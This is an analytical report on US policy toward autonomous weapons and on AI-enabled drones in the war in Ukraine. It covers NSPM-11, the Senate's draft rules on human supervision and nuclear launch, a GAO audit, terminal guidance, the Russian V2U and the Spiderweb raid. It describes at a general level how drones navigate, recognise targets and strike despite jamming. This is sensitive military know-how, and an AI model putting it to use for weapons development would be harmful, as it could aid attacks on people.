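NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, gave the secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. Under the update, the military must adopt AI deliberately, and the systems must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The update must also fit the memorandum's general policy, which includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and ensuring that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

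These instructions leave the Pentagon a lot of discretion. The memorandum does not mention senior review or human judgment over the use of force, and it refers to human oversight only to complain that America's competitors neglect it. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That is close to what the directive already requires of supervised weapons, but it would be hard to achieve with a drone that has lost its radio link. Hegseth could comply by keeping the whole review, or by scrapping it if he judged it an unnecessary barrier.

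The deadlines are also in an odd order. NSPM-11 gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, a month longer than it allows for the directive. On that schedule, the department would rewrite its rules for autonomous weapons before settling how to test the AI inside them. The annual reviews could correct any mismatch, but only after weapons had begun moving through the new process.

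Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, objected to the haste within a week. In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego 2026). He also made a strategic argument that is less common in this debate. US forces depend on allies for bases and overflight rights, which an ally might revoke if an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. An adversary who understood this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

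Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that risk, whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone working on preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by June 26. He assumes in his letter that the update will loosen the rules. NSPM-11 does not order that, but it ties the update to a policy of faster adoption, so the worry is reasonable.

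*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House fact sheet issued with the memorandum, promised that the military would handle AI with "care and seriousness" but gave no details of the coming changes to the directive.

The new version was still pending on July 24, when Just Security argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than overhauling them. No updated text has appeared since, so the new version can't yet be compared with the 2023 one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without releasing it. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", which could end up containing part of the new policy. Withholding the update would be consistent with DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, which describes the department as largely unforthcoming about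 how it applies the directive.

### The Senate's draft law

Five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a defense bill for fiscal year 2027 that would write the review process into law, making it harder for a defense secretary to change than a directive. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. Another part, from Senator Mark Kelly, aims to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026).

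The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and spelled out more of what it requires. Under the draft, a system must:

- allow human operators to supervise it, and give them enough data to do so
- include a way to intervene or shut it down
- have fail-safes that enable manual control
- keep records of how and why it selected targets
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

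The records may matter most after something goes wrong, because investigators could use them to check whether a drone attacked the tank formation its operator chose or similar tanks nearby. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. Outsiders currently cannot tell whether the rules prevent accidents, and even a classified repository would help Congress find out.

The Arms Control Association reads the draft as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the draft's supervision requirement could be stricter than the 2023 directive, which lets senior officials approve a weapon that nobody can watch or stop after launch, such as the radar-hunting Harpy. If the draft requires working supervision throughout an attack, it would rule out that kind of weapon, along with drones meant to keep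 attacking after the enemy jams their links. If it only requires a design that allows supervision when a link exists, it would change much less. Lawmakers will need to settle which it means, because jamming is one of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy.

The committee was firmer on nuclear weapons. Its text would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate one, which would write into US law part of the idea that disappeared from the Political Declaration in November 2023. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets as well, but the committee's text would not do so.

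The draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The office could hardly take on a new class of difficult tests after that cut, even if the statute required them.

The provisions are not yet known to be law. The House Armed Services Committee approved its own version of the defense bill on June 4, the day before NSPM-11, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Both chambers must pass the same text. POGO, a watchdog group, has called the bill "almost done", but in October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards. Congress often finishes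 the annual defense bill in December, and the Senate's language could change or be dropped before then.

### Can the Pentagon carry out its own AI rules?

The best recent evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on October 14, 2026, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's program for putting its AI Ethical Principles into practice. The directive requires weapons that contain AI to meet those principles, so a weak program makes that requirement harder to apply.

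In 2022, the Pentagon set itself 64 lines of effort covering tools, training and procedures, and 29 were unfinished as of April 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division in charge had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February, and that the council meant to resolve problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed the gap in meetings on other work, including guidance for generative AI.

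GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the department in the summer of 2025 about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, and four had not identified operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). But nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to. Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's output once it was in use, and the other three did not know whether anyone would do it.

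Ten projects are too few to describe a department that had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, as GAO cautioned. The audit also did not test senior review, which depends on a handful of top officials rather than on this division. Those officials could examine one weapon carefully even while the wider program struggled. But before they approve an AI weapon for fielding, they must confirm that its use will be consistent with the principles, and they need staff to have checked this. An understaffed division can do less of that checking, especially if the new command sends many weapons for review at once.

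The department's idea of responsible AI has changed too. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth said it means using models "free from usage policy constraints" that could limit lawful military uses. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the same issue. GAO also reports that in August 2025 the chief digital and AI officer, who oversees the program, began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. That under secretary is one of the three officials who sign the first senior review, so the AI office now reports to someone whose approval it may need to question.

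The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. Neither has a completion date, and officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies while the department was restructuring it.

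## What has the war in Ukraine shown about AI in weapons?

In the war, AI has mostly steered weapons to targets that people had already chosen. Because of jamming, both armies use software to control the last stretch of many flights. The likely exception is the V2U, a Russian drone that seems to find and choose its own targets. In 2022, Allen concluded that Russia had probably not used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. By April 2026, his CSIS colleague Kateryna Bondar had concluded that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous weapon.

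### Allen's 2022 assessment

In March 2022, WIRED reported that the maker of the KUB-BLA, a small Russian loitering munition, claimed the weapon could identify targets using AI. Other outlets repeated the story without WIRED's caveat that it was unclear whether the weapon had done so in Ukraine.

In CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*, Allen traced the claim to two press releases. One advertised image recognition for farms and industry and did not mention the KUB-BLA drone. In the other, the arms maker Kalashnikov announced that the KUB-BLA could get its target coordinates from manual entry or from its sensor's image. Allen argued that the second method also fits the Israeli Orbiter 1K, a near-identical drone whose operator picks the target from a video feed. The Orbiter then only stays locked on that target and flies to it, so it is not an autonomous weapon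 under Directive 3000.09.

His reasoning implies that he would have changed his mind if he had seen evidence that the drone selected targets itself, or that it had received an upgrade that let it do so. He also doubted that Russia had enough training data, since pictures of enemy equipment taken from a drone's viewpoint are hard to collect in peacetime. He thought Kalashnikov would have boasted of such a feature, because it was promoting the KUB-BLA to foreign buyers. That argument is good for an export product, but it would be weak for a weapon that Russia wanted to keep secret. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, later noted that the drone had been used rarely and often ineffectively, and that this use had not confirmed its supposed abilities.

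Allen also predicted that a long war would bring more jamming, and that jamming would push Russia toward autonomy. He was right about both.

### Autonomy arrived one function at a time

Bondar (2024), in *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, found that AI on the battlefield was still largely experimental and mostly supported human decisions. Her March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers to explain how AI was spreading. Ukrainian companies tend to develop a single function and sell it as a module, often smaller than a bar of soap, that fits many kinds of drone.

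Navigation without GPS is one such function. Because jammers drown out the GPS signal, the drone's computer compares its camera view with stored satellite and terrain images. Ukraine's long-range drones must cross a belt of jamming about 60 km wide along the border, usually on routes of more than 1,000 waypoints.

Target recognition software detects, classifies and tracks objects. Its range in combat has grown from about 300 meters to an average of 1 km. The Ukrainian company ZIR System sells a module that can distinguish between infantry, civilian cars, trucks and tanks.

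Russian units protect valuable equipment with small jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 meters. Terminal guidance, which Ukrainians call last-mile navigation, lets a pilot lock on to the target from outside that range, and the drone then needs no signal inside it.

None of these functions alone makes a drone an autonomous weapon, but together they come close. A drone that can navigate, recognize a tank and dive at it would be autonomous if it were also allowed to choose its target. ZIR is working on software that would let a drone search a zone and attack what it finds there. Ukraine has few rules on when to allow this. It has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, and in 2024 its defense ministry took part in only one AI-related regulatory initiative, the US-led Political Declaration.

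### One strike, step by step

Drone manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used targeting systems. A strike with it goes roughly like this:

1. A commander decides to attack, and an engineer prepares the explosive.
2. The pilot enters a PIN to unlock the targeting function and flies the drone by live video.
3. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
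4. The pilot searches for a target and confirms it by eye.
5. The pilot locks the system on to the target.
6. The software flies the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly, for instance toward thinner armor.

People make the decisions in steps 1, 4 and 5, which makes this a semi-autonomous weapon under the directive. After step 5, nobody can correct a mistake if the link is lost. The last stretch is short, so the scene has little time to change, but a civilian car could still drive into the scene.

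Even with the software, a typical strike still takes three to six people, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar wrote with Matt Mande in June 2026.

### How much terminal guidance helps

Bondar reports that these systems raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Her evidence is that interviewees from several Ukrainian military organizations and companies agreed on these figures, though some of the companies sell the modules. She gives no mission counts and doesn't compare similar pilots attacking similar targets.

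The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand, so their hit rate would roughly double. A strike counts as a success if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius," so it will probably hit the tank, but not necessarily where the armor is weak.

She adds that a unit can often achieve its aim with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is probably the same estimate restated, because a unit needs on average about eight drones per hit at a 12 percent success rate and between one and two at 75 percent.

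Even a much smaller gain would justify the cost. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module for about $50 to $100. On a $600 drone, a $100 module pays for itself if it raises the success rate by about a sixth, for instance from 30 to 35 percent, not counting the work of installing it. But few drones had such software in 2024, when Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. By June 2026, Bondar and Mande described target recognition and navigation assistance as routine in Ukraine.

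### Small models on cheap chips

Ukrainian developers train small AI models for narrow jobs because a $50 module cannot run a large one. Avengers, a defense ministry team, also found that several specialized models analyzed drone footage much better than a single comprehensive one.

The team built a large collection of labeled battlefield footage. A manufacturer can request footage that matches its drone's camera and usual altitude, then train its model inside the ministry's protected system. Avengers tests models on separate images, including some of tanks under camouflage, in bushes and behind anti-drone nets. The war has given Ukraine the training data that Allen thought was so hard to get.

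Small models are also quick to retrain, which matters because both armies keep changing their decoys and camouflage. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, recognizes aircraft by their sound. Its team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone, then updates every station remotely. If the Pentagon retrained a weapon at that pace, it would have to decide when a retrained model needs a new senior review, which Directive 3000.09 leaves open.

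### Has Russia fielded an autonomous weapon?

Bondar published two reports on Russia in April 2026, which she discussed on CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*. One covers command and control, where Russia is trying to catch up with Delta, the Ukrainian software that combines drone feeds and other intelligence on a shared map. The other, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, contains the claim about a fully autonomous weapon.

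Most of the Russian drones in it are less advanced. The company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded one. The Molniya, a foam-and-plywood drone that volunteers first built in garages, has been far more useful. It originally cost about $300, while the better-known Lancet costs roughly $50,000. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version of the Molniya in September 2025, compared with 400 Lancets. This mass-produced AI weapon is also semi-autonomous, because its operator locks on to a target and the software then follows a moving, high-contrast shape without identifying it.

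The Russian V2U drone carries up to 3 kg of explosive over 40 to 60 km, and Bondar says it searches for, identifies and selects targets by itself. Ukrainian military intelligence also said on June 9, 2025, that the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", according to Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Both accounts mention a Chinese Leetop board with an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, although the agency calls the board an A203 and Bondar calls it an A603.

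The Jetson computer alone proves little. Calibre Defence, a trade publication, points out that many companies use Jetsons in AI-enabled defense systems, including Skydio, a US company whose drones do reconnaissance in Ukraine. The V2U reportedly also runs YOLOv5, a freely available model that finds and labels objects in images. The drone could use this model to recognize a truck, but the model's presence doesn't show what the drone's software does next.

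The missing radio link is better evidence. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, and the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi reported in *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* that the modem used a Ukrainian SIM card. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have chosen their targets after launch. But someone could have chosen them before launch by loading a building's coordinates, as with a cruise missile. The recognition software makes it more likely that the drones searched for targets themselves, but it does not rule out preset coordinates.

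In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. If they did this without an operator, they were selecting their own targets. But V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems, so an operator might have redirected them. The drones' behavior and the lack of a modem in some V2Us are each persuasive evidence of autonomy, but they come from different periods, and Bondar does not link any particular attack to the version without a modem.

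She also suggests that the drones recognize one another by markings painted on their wings and fly as a swarm of six or seven, though she says this is an inference.

Nearly all the evidence on the V2U comes from Ukraine, which has good access to the wreckage but also an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless. Outsiders cannot see what instructions Russia gives the drone before launch or how often it attacks the wrong target. Bondar says Russia has kept refining the drone despite civilian casualties, but she does not say how many there were. A similar dispute over Turkey's Kargu-2 drone in Libya remains unresolved years after a 2021 UN report, as Just Security recounts.

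"Likely" is therefore a fair word for the claim, but CSIS has not used it consistently. In *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest, but later they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both statements can be true if end-to-end autonomy means working out the route, the target and the method of attack from a general goal. Under the directive's less demanding standard, a drone qualifies if it selects and attacks one truck without an operator.

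Investigators have since found the same type of Nvidia computer in a Shahed-136, a much larger long-range drone. Bondar's wreckage data includes 705 parts that could support AI, more than half of them made by US-based companies. Her count includes any processor theoretically capable of running AI, so it shows how hard Russia's supply is to cut off rather than how many of its drones use AI.

### The Spiderweb raid

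On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked four air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones launched from trucks parked nearby. People chose the targets in the raid, which Ukraine calls Spiderweb, although some consider it a milestone for autonomous weapons.

In Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web, pilots controlled the drones through Russian mobile-phone networks, and open-source autopilot software kept the drones steady despite the signal delay, Bondar writes in CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Ukrainian planners had studied Soviet-era bombers in museums to find their weak points, and probably used images of them to train recognition software. Bondar found no public confirmation that software carried out any of the strikes. RBC-Ukraine reported that the head of Ukraine's security service said the operators had received specific targets.

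AI served as a backup. According to the defense publisher Janes, the security service said that some drones lost their signal and then used AI to continue along a planned route. Such a drone was still semi-autonomous if an operator had already assigned it a particular bomber, but not if its software searched for any bomber of the right type. The public accounts do not make clear which happened.

The raid also shows how easily outside analysts can misjudge autonomy. In *Operation Spiderweb*, Grey Dynamics, a private intelligence firm, inferred machine control partly from how the drones maneuvered and partly from the likely absence of operators nearby. But pilots could have flown the drones remotely over the phone networks. Ukrainian specialists made the opposite inference about a Lancet that hit a naval drone, telling CSIS that its flight path looked like a human pilot's. Neither judgment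 is strong evidence without data from the aircraft.

The extent of the damage is also uncertain. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*, while CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites open-source estimates of at least 22 destroyed or damaged. By either count, the raid did enormous damage for its cost. It succeeded mostly because of 18 months of planning and smuggling.

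### Lessons for US forces

Bondar advises the United States mainly on how to develop drones, and less on which to buy. She warns that countries without battlefield footage of enemy equipment must start building their training data well before a war.

Weapons software also needs to be updated quickly. Ukrainian executives told Bondar in 2024 that Russian forces could counter an innovation in as little as two or three days, down from a month or more, so Ukrainian companies keep engineers in workshops near the front. Bondar proposed a formal system for reporting how US drones perform in Ukraine, so their makers could improve them faster.

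Skydio's X2 drone, designed around US military requirements from the early 2010s, used fixed radio frequencies and performed badly against Russian jammers. The company's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine while developing a replacement that resists jamming and can fly without GPS. Bondar wants the Pentagon and civilian regulators to set up ranges where companies can test drones against realistic jamming, because getting permission for such tests in the United States is slow.

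She favors commercial suppliers with civilian customers, since they have more data and steadier income. But she and Mande argue that the government must own the software that coordinates drones from different makers, partly to protect it from "CEO-level decisions". The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic helps explain why government ownership would appeal to officials.

They also want the rewritten directive to treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap, but they are unclear about how far it should go. Their proposed definition covers only software that can select and engage targets without a human. Yet they then say it would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include a program that only suggests targets to an officer.

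### At sea and over long distances

Most of this evidence comes from short flights over land. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, well beyond the standard V2U's range, and a 3 kg warhead that can destroy a truck would do little damage to a warship. Matching camera images to stored terrain doesn't work over open water, which has no terrain to match. Skydio had a milder version of this problem over land, where its visual navigation at first worked only below 30 meters because the cameras detected too few features from higher up.

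Ukraine's long-range strikes also rely more on people. CSIS cites reports that the Lyutyi drone carried out up to four in five of the successful strikes on Russian refineries, but operators fly most of the final approach by hand, following mission plans of 15 to 20 pages. Spiderweb overcame distance by using trucks and Russia's phone network, neither of which is available in the middle of an ocean.

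More capable drones can fly farther. In a 2024 demonstration, the V-BAT, made by the US company Shield AI, flew about 95 km past the front and found a Russian air-defense battery for Ukrainian rockets to strike. Ukraine ordered more than 200 of the company's drones, but Shield AI could build only 120 a year at the time. A force that depends on such aircraft could not replace them if it lost them at the rate Ukraine loses small drones.

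Bondar calls sea and undersea autonomy a major challenge because the systems are more complex and expensive. *Swords and Shields*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, argues more broadly that whether autonomy favors the attacker or the defender depends on how militaries use it, how reliable it is under enemy interference and what it costs. Success rates against vehicles in Ukraine therefore cannot show how well cheap drones would work against a fleet.

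Her lessons about working methods apply to the Pacific better than her numbers do. Jamming would be a problem there too, and constant contact between operators and engineers improved Ukraine's naval drones, which have changed the balance of power in the Black Sea. But the Black Sea is enclosed and close to Ukrainian workshops. In a Pacific war, most engineers would be thousands of kilometers from the fighting, and ships might have to receive new software over the same links the enemy was trying to jam.
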